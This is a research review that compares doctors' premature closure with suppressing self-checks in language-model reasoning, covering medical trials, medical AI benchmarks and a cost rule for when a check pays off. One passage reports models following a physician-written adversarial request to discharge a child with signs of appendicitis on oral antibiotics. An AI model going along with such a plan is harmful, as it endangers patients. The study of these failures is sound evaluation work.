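| Correct diagnoses | 6.49 | 5.90 |
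| Incorrect diagnoses | 5.30 | 5.11 |
| Difference | 1.19 | 0.79 |

Residents who received feedback were significantly more underconfident about their correct diagnoses and about as overconfident as the others about their incorrect ones. A doctor who wants to recheck her weakest diagnoses relies on the difference in the bottom row, which was smaller with feedback. Kuhn and colleagues think that residents became more cautious about everything because they saw their own mistakes. They suspect that Nederhand's participants also settled on one level of confidence for all cases, which happened to suit the easy cases because participants nearly always diagnosed those correctly.

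This is limited evidence against the idea that feedback cures overconfidence. The residents learned only the correct diagnosis, not which findings should have made them doubt their own. They also had just one session, with invented patients. A doctor who heard what happened to her real patients over several years might learn much more.

### Asking doctors to slow down

In the largest of these experiments, *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) tested the simplest advice, which is to be careful, thorough and reflective. They gave 20 cases on a computer to 204 second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. The 108 residents tested in 2011 received this advice, while the 96 tested in 2010 were told to be as quick as possible without making mistakes.

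The careful group spent an average of 89 seconds on each case and was right 45.0% of the time. The quick group spent 69 seconds and was right 44.5% of the time. Each careful resident spent nearly seven minutes more in total and got an average of 0.1 more diagnoses right, a difference well within chance. The groups were residents from two different years and were not randomly assigned, but they would have had to differ greatly in ability to hide a large benefit.

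Some of the same researchers later let residents choose what to reconsider. Forty-seven residents diagnosed 16 cases quickly, then were told to go through them all again, reconsidering the evidence carefully before keeping or changing each answer. They averaged 97 seconds per case the first time and 17 the second. They changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses, although 436 had been wrong or only partly right.

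The changes helped slightly. The number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 309 to 322, or one more for every 57 reconsidered, and the number of flawed diagnoses fell by 3%. Residents had some sense of where their mistakes were, since the diagnoses they changed had scored about half as well as the ones they kept. But they kept more than four-fifths of their completely wrong diagnoses. They also changed six correct ones, whose average score fell from the maximum of 2 to about 1.2. Half of the residents could reread the full case, while the rest saw only the main complaint and a photograph. Those with the full case made more changes but were no more accurate.

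### Why the results differ

Reviews of multiple trials mostly support structured checks, though the expected gains are modest. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) found consistent benefits from guided reflection and from cognitive forcing, in which a doctor follows a rule to stop and consider alternatives. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) pooled 26 studies and estimated that such tools improve accuracy slightly.

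Much of the disagreement between trials probably comes from how doctors used the extra time. The careful residents in the trial by Norman and colleagues had no instructions about what to look for. A doctor who believes her patient has reflux can spend another 20 seconds rereading his history of reflux. Deliberate reflection requires her to write down the sweating and the stairs as evidence against that diagnosis.

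Small differences in the instructions may matter. One trial used cases from the same collection as Mamede's studies and asked some doctors to make a directed search for other diagnoses, but didn't require them to list the findings that supported each one. It found no overall benefit. Another trial compared two checklists. One asked general questions about flawed thinking, such as whether the doctor had considered the weaknesses of mental shortcuts, and didn't significantly help. The other improved accuracy. It listed 25 diseases that could explain the patient's symptoms, including the right one, which the doctors may not have thought of.

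Knowledge also helps to explain who benefits from reflection. In one experiment, reflection made residents more accurate on complex cases but not on simple ones, which they could already solve. Medical students improved only on the simple cases, which they could work out with more effort, because they didn't know enough to solve the complex ones. Reflection therefore seems to work best when a doctor knows enough to find the right diagnosis but missed it at first. A trial will show no effect if its cases are all too easy or too hard for its participants.

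In both of Norman's groups, residents took about 17 seconds longer on cases they got wrong. Doctors naturally spend more time on cases they don't understand, so the extra time didn't necessarily cause the mistakes. Only a trial that assigns the time or the method can test whether thinking longer affects accuracy, and the one by Norman and colleagues found that more time made almost no difference to it.

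Doctors can also drop a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one. In one trial, residents received written cases with an incorrect diagnosis from a referring doctor. After deliberate reflection, the share of cases in which they accepted it fell from 25.9% to 17.6%, yet their final accuracy was about the same as that of residents who hadn't reflected. In a clinic, a doctor who no longer believes the referring doctor's diagnosis can order a scan or ask a specialist, and either could lead to the correct one. Trials with written cases therefore probably underestimate the value of doubt, although they also leave out most of its drawbacks.

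### The cost of too much doubt

Doubt about a correct diagnosis leads to tests the patient doesn't need, which delay treatment. Some of the results will also be wrong. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain take a test for a heart condition that 10 of them have. The test detects 9 of the 10, but it also gives a false alarm for 5% of the people without the condition, or about 50. So about 50 of the 59 people with a positive result don't have the condition, and they may have to take more tests, some of which carry risks.

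The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. If a healthy patient has ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A doctor who orders every test as a precaution will therefore often get false alarms.

Doctors don't always discount such results as they should. A survey of American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants found that they overestimated the chance of common diseases both before and after testing. Cucchetti and colleagues cite a study in which doctors put the chance that their patients had pneumonia at 90%, when only about 15% had it. They conclude that such doctors are likely to order unnecessary tests and treatment and worry their patients for no reason.

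Overconfidence can thus lead to too many tests as well as too few. A doctor who is too sure of her diagnosis stops looking for other diseases, as in the experiment by Meyer's team. If she is wrong, she may also order a series of tests and drugs for a disease the patient doesn't have. More doubt would help with both problems if it applied to the wrong diagnoses, but in the trial by Kuhn and colleagues, feedback mainly added doubt about the right ones.

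In an editorial on the 2010 trial, the physicians Pauker and Wong pointed out that the trial hadn't accounted for the extra time reflection takes. They wrote that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical", and that nobody had shown how to tell when a mental shortcut was about to go wrong (quoted in Reuters Health, *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*, 2010). A doctor's confidence may not help, since the physicians in Meyer's experiment were nearly as confident on cases they almost always got wrong as on cases they usually got right. A required test, such as an electrocardiogram for every patient with chest pain, doesn't depend on how sure the doctor feels.

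## How far the medical comparison applies to language models

The medical research suggests an argument against suppressing a model's checks:

1. Premature closure harms patients.
2. Suppressing checks makes a model settle on an answer earlier.
3. Suppressing checks therefore risks the same kind of harm.

The first premise is sound, but nobody knows how often closure does harm, because studies such as the one by Graber's team included only cases that had gone wrong.

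Whether suppressing self-doubt makes a model settle on an answer sooner depends on the method. Early exit does this by design. Word bans and steering let the model keep reasoning and mainly remove rechecks. A doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early fails to consider alternatives, so the closest match is a method like SEAL, which discourages changes of approach as well as rechecks.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the suppressed checks would have caught the mistakes. Medicine offers little support for this. General advice to be careful hardly improved residents' accuracy, while structured reflection did better. A model that repeats a multiplication is being careful in the general sense but isn't looking for evidence against its answer, so the medical evidence could even support removing such checks. However, VERS lowered accuracy on hard mathematics problems.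 The medical comparison can suggest where to look for harm, but experiments on models are needed to show whether it occurs.

### Questions without a right answer

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence that models commit too early. It defines premature closure as a model giving an answer or advice when it would be safer to ask for more information, abstain, refuse or send the patient to urgent care.

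They first tested five models on multiple-choice questions: 500 from MedQA, which is modeled on the American medical licensing exam, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They deleted the right option from half the questions in each set and shuffled these with the rest. The instructions let the models abstain if no option was appropriate. For the lawyer with cirrhosis, for example, the remaining options might be gallstones, pancreatitis, a stomach ulcer and a return of his prostate cancer, so a model that recognizes cirrhosis should abstain.

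The table shows the share of responses the researchers counted as premature closure, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a safety prompt. The last two rows come from open-ended questions.

| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% | 78% → 53% | 81% → 65% |
| AfriMed-QA | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% | 74% → 48% | 82% → 66% |
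| HealthBench | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% | 45% → 38% | 25% → 19% |
| Adversarial | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% | 91% → 82% | 59% → 51% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models chose an option on about 70% of the questions that had no right answer. The safety prompt lowered the average to 48% by telling them to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. Grok 3 improved the most, but it became less accurate on the questions that had a right answer, probably because it abstained too often. The other four models' accuracy on those questions fell by an average of only 1 point.

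Deleting an answer option leaves the description of the patient complete. A model could therefore notice the problem by working out its own diagnosis and comparing it with the remaining options, and rechecking might help it do so. Questions that leave out facts about the patient test a different ability.

### Patients' questions with details missing

For the open-ended tests, Handler and colleagues used 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. In 181, the user left out details needed for a good answer, but nothing suggested danger. Another 180 also lacked details but described something that might be urgent. The other 500 either gave enough information or called for some expression of uncertainty.

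The models closed prematurely on 73% to 96% of the incomplete low-risk questions, compared with 5% to 36% of the incomplete urgent ones. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to explicit signs of danger but often fail to notice missing information. If a man writes that he is sweating and has chest pain, a model will probably tell him to seek urgent care. If he mentions only indigestion after a heavy meal, it may recommend antacids without asking about other symptoms.

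The figures for low-risk questions probably overstate the resemblance to doctors' premature closure. The researchers counted any direct answer to such a question as closure unless the model asked for clarification. In one case, a patient described recurrent hand tremors, and Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail, gave some interim advice and recommended seeing a doctor. It should perhaps have asked a question first, but a doctor who names many possible causes hasn't settled on one. The ordinary prompt also asked for a "clear, direct" response, which may have discouraged questions.

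The adversarial test used 191 queries that physicians had written to push models into unsafe answers. In one, a five-year-old had fever, nausea and several classic signs of appendicitis, and the user asked for notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan under both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Rechecking the diagnosis wouldn't have prevented this error, because the models followed a dangerous instruction even though the diagnosis was right.

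The safety prompt for these tests told models to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty if they lacked information. It reduced premature closure by 4 to 8 points on HealthBench and by 9 to 20 points on the adversarial queries, without making the models noticeably more hesitant on questions that gave enough information. Every model still failed on more than half of the adversarial queries.

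GPT-5.4 was both one of the tested models and the main judge of the open-ended answers. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly agreed with it, but both could be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) compared four AI judges with two independent clinicians on 50 responses to incomplete questions. The AI judges approved of how the model had handled the missing information in 66% to 84% of the responses, while one clinician approved of 52% and the other of 70%. The choice of judge also affected how models compared. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own answers to be overconfident, while models from three other companies put the figure at 30%.

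Handler and colleagues tested models without suppressing their checks, so their study shows a weakness that models already have, not an effect of suppression. It also doesn't clearly show that models which reason at length are safer. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both reasoning models, yet on MedQA Gemini had the lowest rate of premature closure and DeepSeek had one of the highest. The two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what checking contributes. To measure that, researchers would have to give one model the same questions with and without suppression.

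### Newer models and different wording

Newer models have done much better on similar questions. Afrasyab tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 100 MedQA questions, with reasoning turned on. One version of each question replaced the right option with "None of the other answers is correct". Another removed the patient description and added an option for not having enough information.

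| Model | Chose a wrong answer when the right one was missing | Chose an answer when the patient's details were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6% | 15% |

These rates are far below the 55% to 81% that Handler and colleagues found on MedQA, but the experiments differed in at least three ways: the models were newer, they were reasoning, and the prompt listed abstaining as an option and told them to consider it. Suppressing part of the reasoning could undo some of the improvement if reasoning accounts for much of it, but may matter much less if the prompt's wording accounts for most of it. Afrasyab's experiment can't separate these explanations.

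The result also depends on the questions. When the right option was missing, the same four models chose a wrong answer on 25% to 41% of 200 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly older models on 500 MedMCQA questions, replacing the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, compared with 38% for the older GPT-4o. But the new option was often untrue. For example, a question asking which vitamin prevents scurvy still contains enough information to answer it when vitamin C is missing from the list. A model that knows the answer might reasonably hesitate to choose the new option, so the low rates are weak evidence that models fail to notice gaps.

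The models' confidence is more informative. GPT-5's average stated confidence was 81% on the original questions and 69% on the altered ones. It also gave fewer wrong answers with high confidence than GPT-4o did, even though it abstained less often:

| Altered questions | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "insufficient information" | 19% | 38% |
| Average stated confidence | 69% | 86% |
| Wrong with high confidence | 19% | 43% |

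GPT-5's confidence therefore moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough, much like the internists' confidence in the experiment by Meyer's team.

This matters for methods like DEER, which stop a model's reasoning once it seems sure of an answer. On the altered questions, GPT-4o gave its chosen option an average probability of 88%, based on the kind of token probabilities DEER uses. That is below DEER's usual threshold of 95%, and GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, but the result shows that a model can assign a high probability to an answer when every substantive option is wrong.

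Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis. GPT-5's confidence fell by about 1 point. The researchers see this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but a model was right to ignore the warning, because the questions still had a right answer and all the information they had before.

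### The start of a case

Doctors have to keep several possibilities open at the start of a case, when they know little about the patient. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 models do this. They revealed each of 29 published cases in stages, asking first for a differential diagnosis (a list of the diseases that could explain the findings so far) and later for tests, a final diagnosis and treatment.

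According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, an announcement of the study by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, every model gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information. The models seemed poor at the beginning of a case, during differential diagnosis, where their failure rate was often above 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers".

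That conclusion goes further than the scoring allows. The questions asked the model to select every correct option, and a response counted as a failure if it missed one or included a wrong one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each of them correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all ten right is:

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

This model would fail 80% of the questions without ever settling on a single disease. A model fails a question whether it lists too many diseases or too few, so the failure rate can't show which mistake the models made.

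Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off and didn't give the cases to doctors. Models designed for reasoning averaged 0.76 on a score that combines all the stages, compared with 0.67 for the other models. This fits the idea that reasoning helps with diagnosis, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from models checking their own work.

Another study from April 2026 did compare a model with doctors. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) says it found that o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, and suggests that such models may be especially useful when information is limited. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by allenlimd, points out that only one of the study's experiments compared o1 and doctors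 directly. In that experiment, o1 scored 67% on patients who had just arrived at an emergency department, and two senior physicians scored 50% to 55%. By the time the hospital admitted the patients and had fuller results, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Models may do worse at the start of a case than at the end, as Rao and colleagues found, and still do better than doctors at the start, which doctors also find hard. So a developer can't infer from a model's early mistakes that it settles on a diagnosis more readily than a doctor would.

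Script concordance tests measure whether a new finding changes someone's mind by the right amount, which is closer to premature closure. A question might describe the man with chest pain, suggest reflux, and then add that the pain began on the stairs. The test-taker rates how much more or less likely this makes reflux, and the score depends on agreement with a panel of experts.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reports results for four models on 750 such questions. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, while o1-preview, a preliminary version of o1, scored 58.5%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. According to AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, the study attributes the models' poor results to overconfidence.

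The low score of o1-preview suggests that more reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at revising its conclusions. But the evidence is a single comparison between two models from 2024, both of which are now very old.

### Two failures that the comparison combines

A doctor can fail a patient with chest pain by misreading his electrocardiogram and not rechecking it, or by never noticing that she should order one. People may call both errors premature closure, but each needs a different remedy.

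A model can get the syringe problem wrong in the same two ways. It may calculate 14 × 12 = 158 and not recheck it. Or the question may leave out how many syringes are in each box, and the model may assume 12. Repeating the multiplication can fix the first mistake but not the second, because 14 × 12 is 168 no matter how many syringes each box holds.

Peng and colleagues' prompt reduced rechecking on MATH-500 and made Qwen3-32B better at noticing missing information, so fewer checks don't necessarily lead to more premature closure.

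But that prompt told the model to look for missing information. Word bans and steering don't include that instruction, and they could suppress both activities. NoWait bans "but" and "maybe", words a model might need to point out a gap, as in "But the question doesn't give the patient's age". VERS pushes the model to continue its solution, which could make it continue past missing information. The accuracy tests for these methods mostly used complete problems with known answers, so they can't show whether this happens.

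A model that notices missing information must also ask for the right information. In an example from *MTDiag* (2026), a patient has had a headache for about three weeks, and a model asks only about symptoms of migraine and tension headache. None of its questions would reveal giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness, so counting the questions would make the model seem more thorough than it was.

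*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger experiment. Six models could each ask up to 20 questions when interviewing simulated patients with one to four conditions. When a patient had two equally severe conditions, GPT-5.6 found the one suggested by the opening symptoms about twice as often as the other. This resembles anchoring, and also the mistake of a doctor who correctly diagnoses reflux but misses the heart problem.

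Forcing GPT-5.6 to keep asking questions after it would have stopped didn't help, because it mostly added wrong diagnoses. For patients with three conditions, it had found an average of only 1.4 after 20 questions. Missing information doesn't fully explain its errors. On one of the two sets of cases, GPT-5.6 named exactly the right conditions for 8% of patients when it interviewed them and 11% when it received their full records. A simple statistical program recovered between 79% and 99% from the same records, depending on the number of conditions. The cases were synthetic, so they may be easier for such a program than real patients would be, but the records clearly contained more evidence than the model used.

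New evidence helps models correct themselves when they receive it, but they often answer early. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) revealed 1,035 cases piece by piece to 11 models. The models saw the question first and were told to wait until they had enough information, but more than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. Laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an early answer. In ten-turn cases, GPT-5-mini answered immediately 75% of the time when these results came near the start.

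On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini later corrected most of its wrong early answers. Its first answers were right 76.5% of the time and its final ones 94.8%, almost the same as when it saw the whole case at once. It changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.7%.

Those corrections are far more common than the ones Kang and colleagues found in chains of thought, where usually fewer than 2% of reflections fixed a wrong answer. The first rate is per case and the second is per reflection, but we should still expect a gap because each new turn in the experiment by Fang and colleagues gave the model facts it hadn't seen, while a recheck usually goes over the same facts again. A developer who suppresses rechecks but lets the model keep asking questions and reading test results might therefore keep the more valuable kind of correction. The danger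 is greater if suppression also makes the model stop before those results arrive.

### Where models differ from doctors

A doctor can't forget a patient and diagnose him again from the beginning, but a model can. Running it several times and taking the most common answer removes some of its chance errors. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in 20% of runs. The chance that at least two of three independent runs are wrong is:

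3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10

Three runs would roughly halve the error rate but use three times as much computation, which is far more than any of the suppression methods save. They also wouldn't help with a question that the model misreads every time, just as repeating the multiplication doesn't reveal that the number of syringes is wrong.

Some causes of premature closure in hospitals, such as fatigue and the distraction of a crowded waiting room, have no direct equivalent in language models, so a model should be as careful with its thousandth patient as with its first. But developers can create something like time pressure through token limits, low effort settings and instructions to be brief. This pressure affects easy and difficult cases alike unless the system can tell them apart.

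Researchers can also test models on a scale that would be impractical with doctors. Rao and colleagues collected 16,254 responses, while the largest of the medical experiments on slowing down produced about 4,080 diagnoses. More importantly, a researcher can stop a model mid-solution and continue from the same text with and without suppression, as Vitenko did. Medical trials have to compare different doctors or different cases, or ask the same doctor to look again at a case she remembers. The effect of suppressing checks is therefore easier to measure than the effect of premature closure, and developers don't need the comparison with medicine to study it.

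The last difference makes mistakes by models more dangerous. If one doctor tends to overlook heart attacks in patients with reflux, the harm is mostly limited to her own patients, and a colleague may catch the error. If a widely used model has the same weakness, it can repeat the error in every hospital that uses it. A second copy of the model is less likely than a colleague to catch the error because it has the same weakness.

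A different company's model would be a better second opinion, but its mistakes may overlap too. Afrasyab gave four models the same 50 incomplete questions. They were overconfident on 10%, 26%, 32% and 34% of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of questions on which all four failed would have been:

50 × 0.10 × 0.26 × 0.32 × 0.34 ≈ 0.14

All four models failed on three of the questions, about 20 times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. Some overlap is natural because some questions are harder than others, and three questions are too few for a precise estimate. Still, a hospital that uses one model to check another should expect to catch fewer errors than the models' separate failure rates suggest.

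## When a check is worth its cost

Developers can rarely tell in advance whether a check will find a mistake, so they have to use probabilities to decide whether to run it. Doctors do the same when they order tests, and medicine has had a formula for this decision since 1980. The formula also works for a model's checks, but it needs estimates of how likely the model is to be wrong and how well the check would work.

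### When a doctor should order a test

Stephen Pauker, who later co-wrote the editorial on the time that reflection takes, published the formula with Jerome Kassirer in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The simplest case is a doctor who must either treat a patient or not, with no further test available. Treatment helps patients who have the disease and harms those who don't, so she should treat only if the disease is likely enough. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, write this threshold as:

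treatment threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

Here r is the harm of leaving a sick patient untreated divided by the harm of treating a healthy one. If the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, the doctor should treat when the chance of disease is above 10%.

When a test is available, there are two thresholds. Below the lower one, the disease is so unlikely that the doctor wouldn't treat even after a positive result. Above the upper one, it is so likely that she would treat even after a negative result. In both cases the test can't change her decision, so she shouldn't order it. The formulas in de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, come to:

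lower threshold = (1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − specificity + r × sensitivity)

upper threshold = specificity ÷ (specificity + r × (1 − sensitivity))

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. With a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 95% and r = 9, the thresholds are 0.6% and 51%. The man with chest pain had a 40% chance of a heart attack in the earlier calculation, which falls between the thresholds, so the doctor should test him. If the chance were 70%, she should treat him without testing.

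These formulas leave out the cost of the test itself. De Rooij and colleagues point out that a costly or risky test may not be worthwhile even between the thresholds, especially just above the lower one. They also report that calculated treatment thresholds for tuberculosis are around 2% to 3%, but most physicians say they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. One possible reason is that doctors give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to one caused by untreated disease.

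### A rule for a model's check

The rule below applies the same reasoning to a model's check. It is an original derivation, not a published result. It uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the model's current answer is wrong.
- d is the chance that the check corrects a wrong answer.
- q is the chance that the check spoils a right answer.
- H is the harm of a wrong answer, in dollars.
- c is the cost of the check, in dollars.

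Without the check, the expected harm is pH. With it, the expected harm and cost come to:

p(1 − d)H + (1 − p)qH + c

The check is worthwhile if this total is less than pH, which means that:

pdH − (1 − p)qH > c

The left side is the harm the check prevents minus the harm it causes. Dividing by H and solving for p gives:

p > (c/H + q) ÷ (d + q)

Suppose a check costs one cent, which pays for 500 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose it also corrects 30% of wrong answers (d = 0.3) and makes 0.5% of right answers wrong (q = 0.005).

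| Harm of a wrong answer | Check if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| $0.01 | Never worthwhile |
| $0.10 | 34% |
| $1 | 4.9% |
| $100 | 1.7% |
| $10,000 | 1.6% |

The price of tokens largely determines whether to check when a mistake costs ten cents, but it hardly matters when a mistake costs $100 or more, because c/H is then tiny and the threshold is close to q ÷ (d + q). For a $10,000 mistake, halving the token price lowers the threshold by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, while either halving q or doubling d lowers it from 1.6% to 0.8%.

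The price of a check stops mattering much sooner on a cheap model. The same 500 tokens cost $0.00025 on Claude Haiku 5.5 at its lowest price, so the threshold is 1.7% even when a mistake costs only $1.

High stakes don't justify every check, because some checks introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 100 are wrong. If a check corrects 30 of those but spoils about 50 of the 9,900 right answers, it adds about 20 errors overall, so it wouldn't be worth running even if it took no computation. A developer who needs fewer errors from this model needs a better check, such as a program that tests the answer.

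Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for a check that costs nothing:

d > q × (1 − p) ÷ p

The multiplier (1 − p) ÷ p is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a check that makes more than one in 19 right answers wrong lowers the score, even if it corrects every mistake. Reitich applies this accounting to an earlier result in which GPT-4's score on 200 school-level word problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reconsidered its answers. Nine answers were wrong at first, so reconsidering made between 8 and 17 right answers wrong.

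### How well checks work in practice

The values of d and q vary widely. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions*, had 29 open models answer questions and then revise their answers without new information. The questions came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K and Corr2Cause (questions about cause and effect). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and question set.

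The table shows five combinations. The break-even error rate is q ÷ (d + q), the rule's threshold if tokens were free.

| Model and questions | Wrong at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Break-even error rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83% | 35% | 19% | 35% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 20% | 48% | 4.2% | 8% | +6.5 |
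| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 14% | 21% | 1.4% | 6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 11% | 35% | 5.4% | 13% | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 7.5% | 27% | 2.5% | 9% | −0.3 |

Llama-3.1-70B corrected a larger share of its mistakes than Olmo did but lost accuracy because it also changed nearly four times as large a share of its right answers to wrong ones. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, lost a little accuracy because it had few errors to correct. About half of its first attempts hit a tight token limit, so its figures may not apply to reasoning of normal length.

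Even outside help doesn't guarantee a high correction rate. *Reflection or Re-Generation* (2026) measured revision guided by an "oracle", a source that knows the right answers. Models corrected 17% to 37% of their wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and kept 97% to 99.9% of their right ones. Random guessing would have corrected about 33%. The 30% and 0.5% in the example above are therefore plausible for a fairly good check.

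The wording of the request matters too. All five revision prompts that Zhang tried with 11 models on BoolQ lowered average accuracy. The more forceful prompts, which pushed models to switch answers, added more harmful reversals than corrections. Giving the model extra material can also do damage. Reitich had a Llama model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When it also received material written by another model, it broke 100.

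A model that corrects itself often is not necessarily more accurate. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), some training methods produced more self-correction than the paper's own method but lower accuracy.

Assuming that d stays the same as models improve is also risky, because *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* suggests that stronger models' errors are harder to fix. If d fell from 0.3 to 0.1 in the example, the high-stakes threshold would rise from 1.6% to 4.8%. The same check would then be justified only at a higher chance of error, even though the stronger model would be wrong less often.

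The rule can also show when to stop checking. If an answer starts with a 10% chance of error, and each check corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 0.5% of right ones, the chance of error falls to 7.5% after one check, 5.7% after two and 4.4% after three. If an error does $1 of harm, the threshold is 4.9%, so the model should stop after the third check. But a repeated check tends to miss the errors that the previous one missed. If the second check had only a 15% chance of correcting an error, its threshold would be 9.7%, and the model should stop after the first.

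### Whether anyone can still catch the mistake

H depends on what happens after the model answers. Suppose a model writes a code change that would cause $20 of damage if it were wrong and went into use. A program tests the change first, catches 99% of such mistakes, and has the model try again for five cents. The expected harm of a mistake is then:

0.01 × $20 + 0.99 × $0.05 ≈ $0.25

With the same one-cent check, the threshold rises from 1.8% to about 15%. The developer can leave out many of the model's own checks because the program also catches mistakes. This calculation assumes that the model's check is as likely to find a mistake the program misses as one the program catches. If the model's check mostly finds mistakes the program already catches, it is worth even less.

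When nobody tests the output or nobody can undo the result, H is the full harm. An agent about to delete files or send a payment should therefore check more readily than one drafting an email that a person will read first. It has to check a payment before sending it, whereas a wrong number early in a chain of thought may still be caught later.

Developers often won't know H. Medicine has the same problem, and Nixon and colleagues think Pauker and Kassirer's approach hasn't spread further mainly because it requires doctors to put a number on every harm and benefit in advance. They suggest starting with the probability and working out how much worse failing to treat would have to be than treating unnecessarily. For example, a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her is about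 16 times as bad as treating her unnecessarily, and Nixon and colleagues judge that it isn't.

A developer can do the same by solving the rule for H:

H > c ÷ (pd − (1 − p)q)

With a 3% chance of error and the same one-cent check, the check is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $2.41. Judging whether a mistake would cost more than that is much easier than estimating its exact cost. At a 1.5% chance of error, the bottom of the fraction is negative, so the check isn't worthwhile at any level of harm.

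The rule treats spoiling a right answer as no worse than leaving a wrong one uncorrected. Some developers may disagree, as the physicians treating tuberculosis seem to. Zhang proposes a formula that weights spoiled answers separately, though the experiments weight both errors equally. If a spoiled answer counted three times as much, the high-stakes threshold in the example would rise from 1.6% to 4.8%.

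### Estimating the chance of error in time

Using the rule requires an estimate of p for each answer before the check runs. A model's average error rate isn't enough, because it would lead to the same decision for every answer. The model's stated confidence is a poor guide to p, as the tests with missing medical information showed, so several researchers have looked for better signals inside the model.

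Researchers usually report how well a signal works as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a solution that will turn out right, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model to play a game in which it combines six numbers to reach a target. Probes on the model's activations predicted whether its final answer would be right. The predictions were better than chance early on, but they were most accurate near the end, when there was the least reasoning left to skip, reaching an AUC of about 0.94.

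The team then tried to make the model more accurate by steering it along the directions that predicted success. In one of the better results, steering corrected five of 256 answers and made three correct ones wrong. No version helped consistently. So a developer may be able to tell that an answer is probably wrong without having a way to fix it.

A high chance of error also doesn't guarantee that a check will help. For each GSM8K problem, Reitich had one model choose between two answers written by another. On the longest problems, with six or more sentences, the first answer was wrong 46% of the time. The choosing model corrected only about 4% of these wrong answers and replaced about 8% of the right ones with wrong ones, so accuracy fell. This group had only 134 problems, and Reitich picked sentence count after comparing six features, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

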